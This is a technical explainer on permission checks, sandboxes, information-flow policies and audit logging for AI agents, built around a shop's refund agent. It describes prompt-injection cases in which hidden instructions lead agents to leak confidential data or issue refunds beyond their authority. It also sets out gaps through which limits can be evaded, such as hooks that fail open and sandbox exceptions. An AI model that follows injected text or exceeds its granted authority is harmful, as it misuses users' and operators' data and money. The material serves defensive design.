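This order can be inconvenient, but it makes rules from different people safe to combine. A company's administrator, a developer and a project's shared settings can all supply rules, and a new deny rule from any of them can only make the result stricter. Claude Code can therefore apply a downloaded project's deny and ask rules immediately, but it doesn't apply the project's allow rules until the developer agrees to trust the folder.

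In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user when a command matches no rule, unless it recognises the command as read-only. ScopeGate would refuse an unlisted tool. Claude Code's default is more convenient for a developer who can't list every useful command in advance, but it relies on the judgement of whoever answers the prompt.

### Removing a tool or blocking a call

A deny rule with only a tool name, such as `Bash`, removes the tool's description from the model's context. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them.

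Removing a tool is more reliable than blocking specific calls to it, because there is no pattern to get wrong. It is also cruder, since an agent without a shell can't run the tests. Blocking keeps the tool useful, and a refusal can prompt the model to explain the problem to the developer or to look for another way to do the same thing.

Neither method covers other tools that have the same effect. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, the harness applied a restriction to its built-in file tools but not to the shell. People publish such reports when something goes wrong or they find a flaw, so the count doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

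### What a hook can override

Claude Code's rules can match text or an exact value, but they can't test whether an amount is above 100. A developer can add that test with a PreToolUse hook, usually a script, which Claude Code runs just before a tool call. According to Anthropic's hook reference, the hook receives the tool's name and input and can return "allow", "ask" or "deny". In unattended runs it can also return "defer", which pauses the run until another program supplies a decision.

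All matching hooks run in parallel and the strictest answer wins, so their order doesn't matter as it does for LangChain's nested layers. The hooks' answer then combines with the rules as follows, for an ordinary tool in Manual mode:

| Hook's answer | No matching rule | Allow rule | Ask rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Usually a prompt | Runs | Prompt | Blocked |
| Allow | Runs | Runs | Prompt | Blocked |
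| Ask | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Blocked |
| Deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A hook can therefore make any rule stricter, but its approval skips only the default prompt. If the shop ran its refund agent on Claude Code, it could put the refund tool on the allow list and write a hook that returns "ask" for any amount above $100.

By default, if the script crashes, times out or has a misspelled path, Claude Code treats the hook as having made no decision and continues. This is dangerous because the refund tool is on the allow list, so the $240 payment goes through. An exit code of 2 blocks the call, but an exit code of 1, the usual signal for failure, doesn't. Developers can make the hook fail closed by setting `onFailure` to "block", and any hook that enforces a policy should have this setting.

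Deny rules also have an exception. Developers can install a "mod", a plug-in whose functions run inside Claude Code's process and can respond after the hooks. On a computer with neither company-managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks. Toledo and Tanter designed their protected aspects to prevent this kind of override.

### Command text and its effects

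A permission check compares a rule for the shell tool with the text of the command, which is only indirect evidence of what the command will do. Developers who deny `aws` commands want to protect their cloud account, but a command that doesn't match the rule can have the same effect on the account. A command's effect can also depend on the environment it runs in. For example, running the tests executes whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have edited those files a minute earlier.

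Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that a Bash rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Zhong and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their reports, 52 of which involved a filter that judged a command's text and missed its effect. Text rules still stop ordinary mistakes and spare the developer prompts for routine commands. But adding patterns won't make them a firm limit, because a command's effect depends on things outside its text.

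A limit that must hold has to apply to what a command does, and this requires a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox uses the operating system to restrict which files a shell command can read or change, and a proxy outside the sandbox to restrict which internet domains it can contact. Every program the command starts inherits these limits. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide as of May 2026, commands could by default change files only in the working folder but read almost any file on the computer.

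The sandbox has gaps of its own:

- It covers shell commands but not the built-in file tools, which only the permission rules govern.
- By default, if it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A setting turns this into an error.
- When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. The developer has to approve this, and another setting rules it out.
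- The proxy checks the name of the destination, not the encrypted contents.

A sandbox also permits any damage within its limits. An agent that may edit the project can delete the project.

The sandbox and the permission rules resolve conflicts in opposite ways. In the sandbox settings, permission to read a folder overrides a ban on reading the larger folder that contains it. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance that users can therefore widen their own access, whereas they cannot override an administrator's deny rule. To protect a folder, an administrator needs both a deny rule for the built-in tools and a sandbox setting that stops users from adding exceptions.

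Zhong and colleagues moved the check into a file system called YoloFS. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks for permission when a program tries to read a sensitive file, whatever command started the program. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and the changes in the other 3 were still waiting for the user's review. No file system can hold back an action like a refund, though, because the request leaves the computer immediately.

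### Whose authority the agent uses

A permission check must also identify whose permissions to look up. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes authentication, which establishes who sent a request, from authorization, which decides whether the sender may take the requested action for a particular person and task. For example, a payment service can correctly identify a shop's agent without having a good reason to make the payment it requests.

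The classic failure is the confused deputy, which *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines as a program that, as a consequence of a user's request, exercises a privilege that it holds and the user lacks. In the original case, which the paper retells, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory. A user asked it to save debugging output and gave the name of a billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the file.

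An agent whose account has more access than the user's can reveal data the user isn't allowed to see. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent has access for administrative work, so it can answer. If the database checks only the agent's identity, the request looks legitimate.

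If the agent acts with the user's authority, the salary request fails as it should, but the agent can still do everything the user can do, including things unrelated to the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this kind of misuse: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." For example, if a support clerk may refund any order, an instruction hidden in one customer's ticket can lead the agent to refund another customer's order.

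Models often attempt an unauthorised action when injected text presents it as a necessary part of the task. In a test of 27 models reported by Mellafe Zuvic, cheaper models of the kind companies use for high-volume work attempted such an action in 60% of trials on average, and the leading models did so in 19%. The test environment kept the actions from taking real effect, so these figures count attempts.

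Delegated authority is narrower than the user's own. For this ticket, the shop could issue a credential that covers only refunds on the headphone order, up to $240, for the next hour. The agent then has no authority over other orders for the hidden instruction to exploit. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it should pass on only the authority that work requires. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that every step in the chain should be cryptographically traceable to a grant by a human.

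*DelegateGuard* (2026) finds that narrowing permissions contains several kinds of attack, including sending data to unauthorised outside destinations, expanding one's own authority and reusing revoked authority. But the paper also proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of data cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders. The shop's agent must be able to email the customer, so the shop still needs a content filter for those emails.

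### Approval by a person

An "ask" verdict passes the decision to a person, so the check depends on that person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most prompts concern harmless commands. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which the researchers replaced the text of one prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support a mode in which a classifier replaces most prompts, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Still, the decline over the session is consistent with approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without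 reading after many prompts.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People seldom overstate their own carelessness, so it is probably more common than these answers suggest.

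The form of an approval prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on one line. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because they can judge a plan written in ordinary language. In an experiment by Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that described each action in plain words. When they had to decide on all 18 actions, they blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the assigned task. That is far better than 13.6%, but the session was short and the actions were different, and some were quite mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

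Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The study doesn't establish why this group was more lenient, but it shows that letting users set rules in advance doesn't guarantee stricter control.

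Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and automatic reviews that they could neither inspect nor control much.

Many people avoid repeated prompts by saving an approval. In Claude Code, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a shell command usually creates an allow rule that applies to all future sessions in the same code repository, whereas an approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. The saved rule can be broader than the command the user approved. For example, approving `npm test` saves `npm test *`, which also covers the command with any arguments. A saved allow rule can't override a deny or ask rule.

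Rules that users write themselves are often much broader. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Its figure for rules that permit any command is 5%, with another 43% for rules that permit any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

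Claude Code asks the person running the session for permission. If that person is the support clerk, the clerk can approve the shop's $240 refund alone, without the second key that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted. The shop has to send the request to a manager, show the amount and the order in plain words, and make the approval valid for that refund only.

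## Permission checks that use the history of the run

A limit on the size of each refund does not limit the total refunded. Suppose the customer with the broken $240 headphones persuades the shop's agent to issue five refunds of $100 each. Each refund passes the permission check, so the customer receives $500 without a manager's approval, more than twice the price of the headphones.

The shop can prevent this with a running total. Before each refund, the check adds the proposed amount to what the agent has already refunded on that order, and requires a manager's approval if the sum exceeds $100. The first refund passes because it brings the total to exactly $100. The second would bring the total to $200, so it is held for approval.

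### Counting earlier actions

A check that limits a customer's total refunds needs an accurate total. If it counts only the refunds in the current session, the customer can open five tickets and start from zero each time, so the total should come from the payment records. A model can also request five refunds in one output. If the harness runs them at the same time, a check that counts only completed refunds checks each one without counting the other four. The check should therefore reserve the money when it approves a refund, before the payment goes out.

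*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. For the shop, the trigger would be a refund, the check would be whether the running total exceeds $100, and the enforcement would be to ask a manager. The check is an ordinary function that receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far. It can add up earlier refunds, but a programmer has to write the code for this. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider, though the last option sets no firm limit because the model then chooses the next action.

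Wang and colleagues tested the language on several kinds of agent, including one that controls a robot. Without rules, this agent completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks, depending on the category. Adding rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules came from descriptions of the risks in the test, so this result shows that the language can block hazards somebody has already listed.

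In *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy gives each permitted action a quota, and the monitor deducts from the quota before the tool runs. The monitor handles one call at a time, so five simultaneous refunds cannot all use the same allowance. A failed call still uses up quota, which is inconvenient when the payment service times out but safer, because the money may have gone out anyway. Quotas count actions, not money. The shop could allow one refund of at most $100 per task, which caps the total at $100 but also rules out two refunds of $50.

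Agenra's decision-making code is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates the policy and passes on the calls, or the declarations of what each tool does. When Shivakumar and colleagues registered a batch tool with fewer effects than it had, the monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. The shop's bulk-refund tool could cause the same problem.

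Quotas also make a policy harder to change safely, because widening one permission can block a legitimate task and allow an unwanted one. Suppose the first permission in a policy allows one deletion of file B, and the second allows one deletion of file A. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. Because the monitor uses the first permission that fits, deleting A now uses up the widened one. The agent can no longer delete B afterwards, but it can delete A a second time.

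Agenra includes a checker that compares an old policy with its replacement. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test it. The checker approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the other 30. An approved revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising a limit on emails from one to two keeps every old workflow but also permits a second email.

### An email that depends on what the agent has read

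The refund rule depends on what the agent has done, but other rules depend on what it has read. For example, an email to an outside address is harmless if the agent has read only a public brochure. If it has read a confidential file, the email may contain a secret. If it has also read a stranger's document, the instruction to send that secret may have come from the stranger. The tool and the recipient can be the same in all three cases.

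*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system developed by sasylabs that handles both kinds of rule. FORGE wraps the harness's calls to models and tools, and records each message, tool call and result as an event in a graph. An arrow from one event to a later one means that the first may have influenced the second. Any message in the model's context could have affected its output, so FORGE draws an arrow to the output from every one of them, without trying to work out which ones the model used. This can cause unnecessary refusals, but leaving out an arrow can hide a leak.

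An ordinary log lists events in chronological order. When several agents work at once, many earlier events had no influence on the action in question, and the graph leaves them out.

In Palumbo and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside company. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to the attacker:

| Event | What happens | Fact for the policy |
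|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| v2 | The agent requests the outside document | |
| v3 | The document arrives, with the injected instruction | UntrustedInput(v3) |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | |
| v5 | The file arrives, with confidential contents | SensitiveInput(v5) |
| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | ExternalSend(v6) |

The graph adds two more facts, DependsOn(v6, v3) and DependsOn(v6, v5), because both files were in the context when the model proposed the email. The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language first developed for querying databases. In slightly simplified notation, the rules are:

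```
Tainted(x)    if UntrustedInput(x)
Tainted(x)    if DependsOn(x, y) and Tainted(y)
HasSecret(x)  if SensitiveInput(x)
HasSecret(x)  if DependsOn(x, y) and HasSecret(y)
Deny(a)       if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)
```

The denial follows in five steps:

1. UntrustedInput(v3) gives Tainted(v3).
2. DependsOn(v6, v3) and Tainted(v3) give Tainted(v6).
3. SensitiveInput(v5) gives HasSecret(v5).
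4. DependsOn(v6, v5) and HasSecret(v5) give HasSecret(v6).
5. ExternalSend(v6), Tainted(v6) and HasSecret(v6) give Deny(v6).

If the agent had not read the internal file, steps 3 and 4 would fail and these rules would not block the email. The second and fourth rules are recursive. They can apply to their own results, so they follow influence through a chain of any length, for example when one agent summarises the document and another writes the email.

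The same language can express the running total. With a fact for the amount already refunded, the rule is:

```
Deny(a)  if Refund(a, order, amount)
         and RefundedSoFar(order, total)
         and total + amount > 100
         and not Approved(order)
```

Palumbo and colleagues use a similar sum to make a coding agent run security scans. Their rule blocks further edits once unscanned edits exceed 1,000 lines. Its total leaves out the proposed edit, so the edit that crosses the threshold still goes through. A refund rule has to include the proposed refund in its total, as the one above does.

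### How FORGE reaches a verdict

FORGE goes through the same procedure for every action that could have outside effects:

1. It finds the model message that led to the action.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received that message's whole history.
3. It collects facts about the action, about the user and from the graph. The user's identity and roles come from credentials that the policy engine verifies itself.
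4. The policy engine works out everything that follows from the facts and the rules.
5. If the results include a Deny, FORGE blocks the action and tells the agent why. If they include an Allow and no Deny, the action runs. If they include neither, the operator's default applies.

A denial therefore always wins, as in Claude Code. The shop should set the default to refusal for any tool that moves money.

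FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee depends on two conditions, one of which is complete mediation in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. FORGE covers the tool calls of several frameworks and two common Python libraries for web requests, but not code that opens a raw network connection.

The other condition is faithful observation, meaning the facts must correctly describe what happened. It fails if somebody marks a confidential file as public, or if a component restarts and loses its part of the graph. It can also fail when a wrapped function starts several background tasks, because a task may send a message before FORGE has recorded it. In that case the policy engine correctly applies the rules to an incomplete history.

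Palumbo and colleagues tested an attack like the one in the table on GPT-4.1 mini. When the only defense was an instruction not to leak data, the model sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials, because the injected text was disguised as a compulsory compliance audit. FORGE blocked every such email under all three policy settings, and the agent still completed a harmless email task each time. Five trials with a small model are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, but FORGE's rules block the emails regardless of which model is used.

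### Business rules and approvals

The FORGE test most relevant to the shop uses τ²-Bench, in which simulated customers ask an airline or a retailer to change bookings, cancel orders or pay refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated each company's written policy into several dozen Datalog rules. They ran three leading models with and without enforcement, keeping the written policy in the prompt both times. With enforcement, the average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer.

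The airline gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked a call. For example, it blocked 22 calls that added checked bags no customer had asked for. Success on the tasks with blocked calls rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while on the others it stayed at 84.8%. A refusal with a reason seems to help the agent correct itself.

The benchmark's success rates do not measure compliance with the whole policy. In 17 of the shop's trials without enforcement, the agent looked up products before the customer had logged in, which the policy forbids. The benchmark gave full marks to 13 of those trials.

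Rules about approval also depend on history. In MALADE, a system of five agents that study the side effects of drugs, an agent must obtain approval in its own current session before it queries a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and their final answers were correct in all 15 trials either way. This is good evidence that agents can recover from a refusal. It is weaker evidence for the value of approval, because FORGE told the agent to keep asking until it got approval.

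With 32 agents running at once, the median check took only 0.19 milliseconds in the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal. In MALADE, the average trial grew from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mainly because agents had to register and then repeat their queries.

### Labels on the context and on single values

The rules for tainted and secret events are a simple form of information-flow control, which labels data, passes the labels on to whatever the data influences, and stops data with certain labels from reaching certain destinations. Confidentiality labels record who may receive the data, and integrity labels record whether its source is trusted. When data from two sources is combined, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. For example, a summary of a public, untrusted document and a confidential, trusted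 one is labeled confidential and untrusted.

Anything in a language model's context can influence its output, so strict labelling soon marks everything the model produces as untrusted. The shop's agent begins each task by reading a ticket from a stranger, so a rule against refunds after any untrusted input would stop it from ever paying one.

Palumbo and colleagues measured the drawbacks of strict labels on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in tool results. They ran two policies in FORGE. The first, taken from an information-flow system called FIDES that Costa and colleagues published in 2025, forbids consequential actions once the context contains untrusted text. The second, Palumbo and colleagues' own provenance policy, checks where individual arguments came from. In every configuration below, the harness also repeated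 the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request alone | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a filter on available tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

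The provenance policy is about as secure as the information-flow policy and completes nearly twice as many tasks, but it still completes far fewer than prompting alone. The tool filter, in which a model selects the permitted tools from the user's request, prevents most attacks and loses about half as many tasks as the provenance policy. All these runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and a fixed style of attack, so the figures are better for comparing policies than for predicting how a current agent would do.

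Most of the remaining successes under FORGE were attacks that it had blocked but the benchmark still counted. Excluding these, the attack success rates were 0.3% for the information-flow policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The attacks that did succeed all aimed to make the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. This required no tool call, and FORGE did not check the final answer.

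The provenance policy requires a trusted source for each important value. After reading untrusted text, the agent may still send money to an account if the account number appears in the user's request or in the operator's records. The user must also have asked for that kind of action.

The source of a file name isn't always enough to decide whether the agent may delete that file. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, every file name comes from the same directory listing, so the source doesn't show which file is the right one. FORGE therefore works out which listed file is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. But once that file is gone, a new listing has a new largest file, and the agent could go on deleting. A further rule blocks a deletion if any listing in the history has a different largest file.

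Changing the layout of the system can also limit the spread of labels, but only partly. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated, without a language model, groups of agents that pass labelled information to each other. An agent that received sensitive information kept the sensitive label permanently. In groups of five working agents, sending everything through a central agent increased the share of tool calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points over the ideal layout, in which agents that need each other's results exchange them directly.

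Dividing the work among more agents reduced the spread, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. However, more agents can mean many more connections to monitor. No layout stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

Agenra allows this through trusted tools. An application can declare that a tool selects only the approved fields of a private report, and the monitor then labels the tool's output as public. If the tool includes a private field by mistake, the label is wrong and the monitor lets the field out. A person can also approve a release, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue.

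Labels can also fail to record that a source influenced the model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that a model processes text from many sources as one stream, so designers have to decide which parts to label separately.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint. FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 of the 140 scenarios where the data had no influence on the action, and NeuroTaint raised one in 1. FIDES missed the influence in 23 of the 40 scenarios where the data affected the action without being copied into it, and NeuroTaint missed it in 3. However, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios designed to confuse it with several sources on overlapping topics. The scenarios come from the same paper, so the comparison may favour NeuroTaint.

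### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the design. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the planning model never reads.

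Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and email him about a 3 p.m. meeting. The program reads the channel, asks the quarantined model for the address and sends the message. An instruction hidden in the channel cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

CaMeL therefore tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks the tags before each tool call. A policy that accepts only trusted addresses would stop the message to the attacker, but also the message to Bob, because his real address comes from the same channel.

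Each tag applies to a single value, so one untrusted value does not taint the whole plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, expresses this benefit as the property that changing untrusted data cannot change any value the system treats as trusted.

Later work found cases where the tags need to cover more. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to examine several versions of the two-model design. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the program then sends. Tags on the data prevent this in the plan the paper examines, whatever the quarantined model does.

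Tags that record where each value came from do not prevent every leak, because a program can reveal a secret by branching on it. For example, it might send "yes" if the notes mention a merger and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the notes, but the recipient learns whether they mention a merger. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values affected by such a branch.

Refusals can also leak information, because the arguments of a blocked request may reveal the private notes to an attacker who can see them. According to the same proofs, showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless, so a shop that reports refusals to customers should leave out the arguments.

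CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents kept this text out of their planning. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step to email the applicants' details to the outsider.

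The remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data to the next agent through separate channels. On a benchmark that Peters-Gill and colleagues built, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. The separate channels barely change the average success rate, but they close a route that an attacker could use deliberately. They also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly for the strongest models. If the shop splits its work between a reception agent and a refund agent, the customer's complaint should reach the refund agent as data.

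CaMeL checks each call when it happens, so it can block a wrong call but cannot detect a missing one, such as an email that a shop requires to be sent to the customer after every refund. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before any tool runs and checks every possible path through it for rule violations. If it finds a path that breaks a rule, it sends that path back to the planning model for repair.

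In a test with seven faulty plans for handling security alerts, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they chose most of the rules for being hard to express in CaMeL. CaMeLoT still relies on CaMeL for some checks, such as checking who can read a shared file when the program uses it.

Planning ahead can keep an agent from completing tasks even without an attacker. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Both blocked 17 of the tasks, and 22 more failed under both because the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably fail less often.

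The design does not suit tasks whose necessary steps appear only in untrusted data, such as "Follow the instructions in this email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the planning model cannot write the program for such a task in advance.

### Who writes the policy

All of these systems enforce rules that somebody has given them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the rules from possible harms. The method comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. The designers list the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss that would result if the agent damaged it. They then look for behaviour that could cause the loss and write a rule against it.

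One example is an agent that resolves clashes in a calendar. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly. The analysis leads to two rules. Emails must not include event details that should be kept private from the recipient, and each attendee must receive one email for every change to an event.

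Doshi and colleagues suggest four kinds of rule, which block an agent's action or data flow, require it, allow it without asking, or send it to the user for confirmation. This reserves confirmation for the cases that need a person's judgement.

One obvious way the shop can lose money is by refunding more than the customer paid. A designer who starts from that loss will write a rule about the total refunded on each order, while one who starts from the refund tool's arguments will probably limit the amount of each call and miss the five refunds.

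Somebody must also supply the labels that the rules use. Doshi and colleagues want every tool on an MCP server to carry labels that show what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. This is reasonable for tools a company builds itself, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification, since a careless or dishonest supplier could label private data as public. So far, the proposal has been tested only in a formal model, where a program searched short sequences of actions and found no violations once the rules were in place.

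Missing rules are hard to notice. Agenra's test policy for sending a report initially required the text to be public, but did not require it to come from the tool that removes private fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from earlier trials, the policy allowed five messages with the wrong text. An added rule blocked all five, but it does not check what goes into the tool, so an attacker's text could pass through the tool and reach the recipient. Even a complete policy would still let the agent choose poorly among the permitted actions.

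Many companies already have written policies, and a language model can translate them into formal rules. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robot were right about 96% of the time when they flagged a task as hazardous, but they found only 71% of the hazardous tasks.

To study the errors in more detail, Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy into Datalog five times. For each translation, a model judge checked recorded actions against the original policy. The translator revised its rules until they agreed with the judge or the researchers' procedure attributed the difference to a mistake by the judge. The researchers then tested each finished policy on three new tasks, five times each. Two of the five policies succeeded in all 15 trials, as the handwritten policy did, and the worst succeeded in 10.

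Nearly all the failures came from one misreading. The airline allows a cancellation if the customer meets any of several conditions, such as having a business-class ticket or having booked within the last 24 hours. Travel insurance also counts, but only if the customer cancels because of illness or bad weather. The faulty translation required illness or bad weather for every cancellation, so it blocked customers who qualified in other ways.

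The judge had missed the mistake because the recorded actions included only three cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule that forbade every cancellation would have looked perfect on those examples. Testing a translated policy requires examples of actions it should allow as well as actions it should block.

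## What agent logs record and what they prove

Checks that use a run's history need an accurate record of the run, as do people who have to explain a refund later. Suppose the manager approves the $240 refund for the broken headphones and the payment goes out. A month later, an accountant asks who authorised it. The chat transcript ends with the model telling the customer that the refund is on its way, but doesn't show who approved it.

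### The records one refund should leave

To reconstruct the refund, the shop needs seven kinds of record:

| Record | Contents | Identifiers that join it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The ticket, the time and the customer's verified identity | Conversation |
| Model output | The exact model version and its output | Conversation, tool call |
| Proposed call | The tool, the order number and the amount of $240 | Tool call |
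| Verdict | The policy version, the facts it used and the result | Tool call |
| Approval | The manager's identity and the amount and order the manager saw | Tool call, approval |
| Execution | The final arguments and the start time | Tool call, attempt |
| Outcome | The amount paid, or the error | Attempt, payment |

The log for this refund contains two verdicts, one that holds the call for approval and one that allows it after approval. The log needs to include the policy version with each verdict. If the shop later raises its limit to $150, an unapproved refund of $120 may be a breach or allowed, depending on which version applied that day.

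When an agent issues a refund, the log needs separate records of the proposed call and its execution because middleware may change the amount in between. Each attempt also needs its own identifier. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether three payment requests came from three refunds or from one refund that the harness retried.

### What OpenTelemetry standardises

These identifiers are useful only if every component passes them on. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines common formats for this. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation. Spans with the same trace identifier form a trace, which shows how one request passed through several programs.

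OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the tool's name and the call's identifier each time a tool runs. Recording the arguments and result is opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A default trace would therefore show that a refund tool ran, how long it took and whether it failed, but not how much it refunded.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists operations such as calling a model, invoking an agent and executing a tool, but none for a policy verdict or a human approval, so the shop has to define those fields itself.

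The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the site of the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, that the project still labelled them "Development" and had made no official release by 21 August. A query that depends on current field names may find nothing after an upgrade. Developers must also write the recording code for each agent framework and update it as the framework changes. Because this takes so much time, OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the agents' plan and the resulting code (*Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions*, 2026).

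Some products already log decisions in their own format. *Claude Code*, a guide from the monitoring company Last9, lists one event for the answer to a permission prompt and another for the completed tool call, with an identifier shared by all events that follow from the same user prompt. OpenAI's Codex also logs a decision and then a result, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Logs from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, distinguish actions that the user approved from actions that ran automatically under existing permissions, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

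### An executed action without a verdict

With shared identifiers, the shop can check whether its permission check covers every refund. It takes the list of payments from the payment service and looks for an earlier verdict that allowed each one:

| Payment | Tool call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | c1 | Allowed |
| $240 | c2 | Held, then allowed after approval |
| $85 | c3 | None |

The $85 payment is below the limit, so nobody would complain about it. But the missing verdict suggests that some route to the payment service avoids the check, perhaps through the bulk-refund tool, and the next payment by that route may be $850. The PatternOps study of controls that change during a run found lost coverage by joining records this way.

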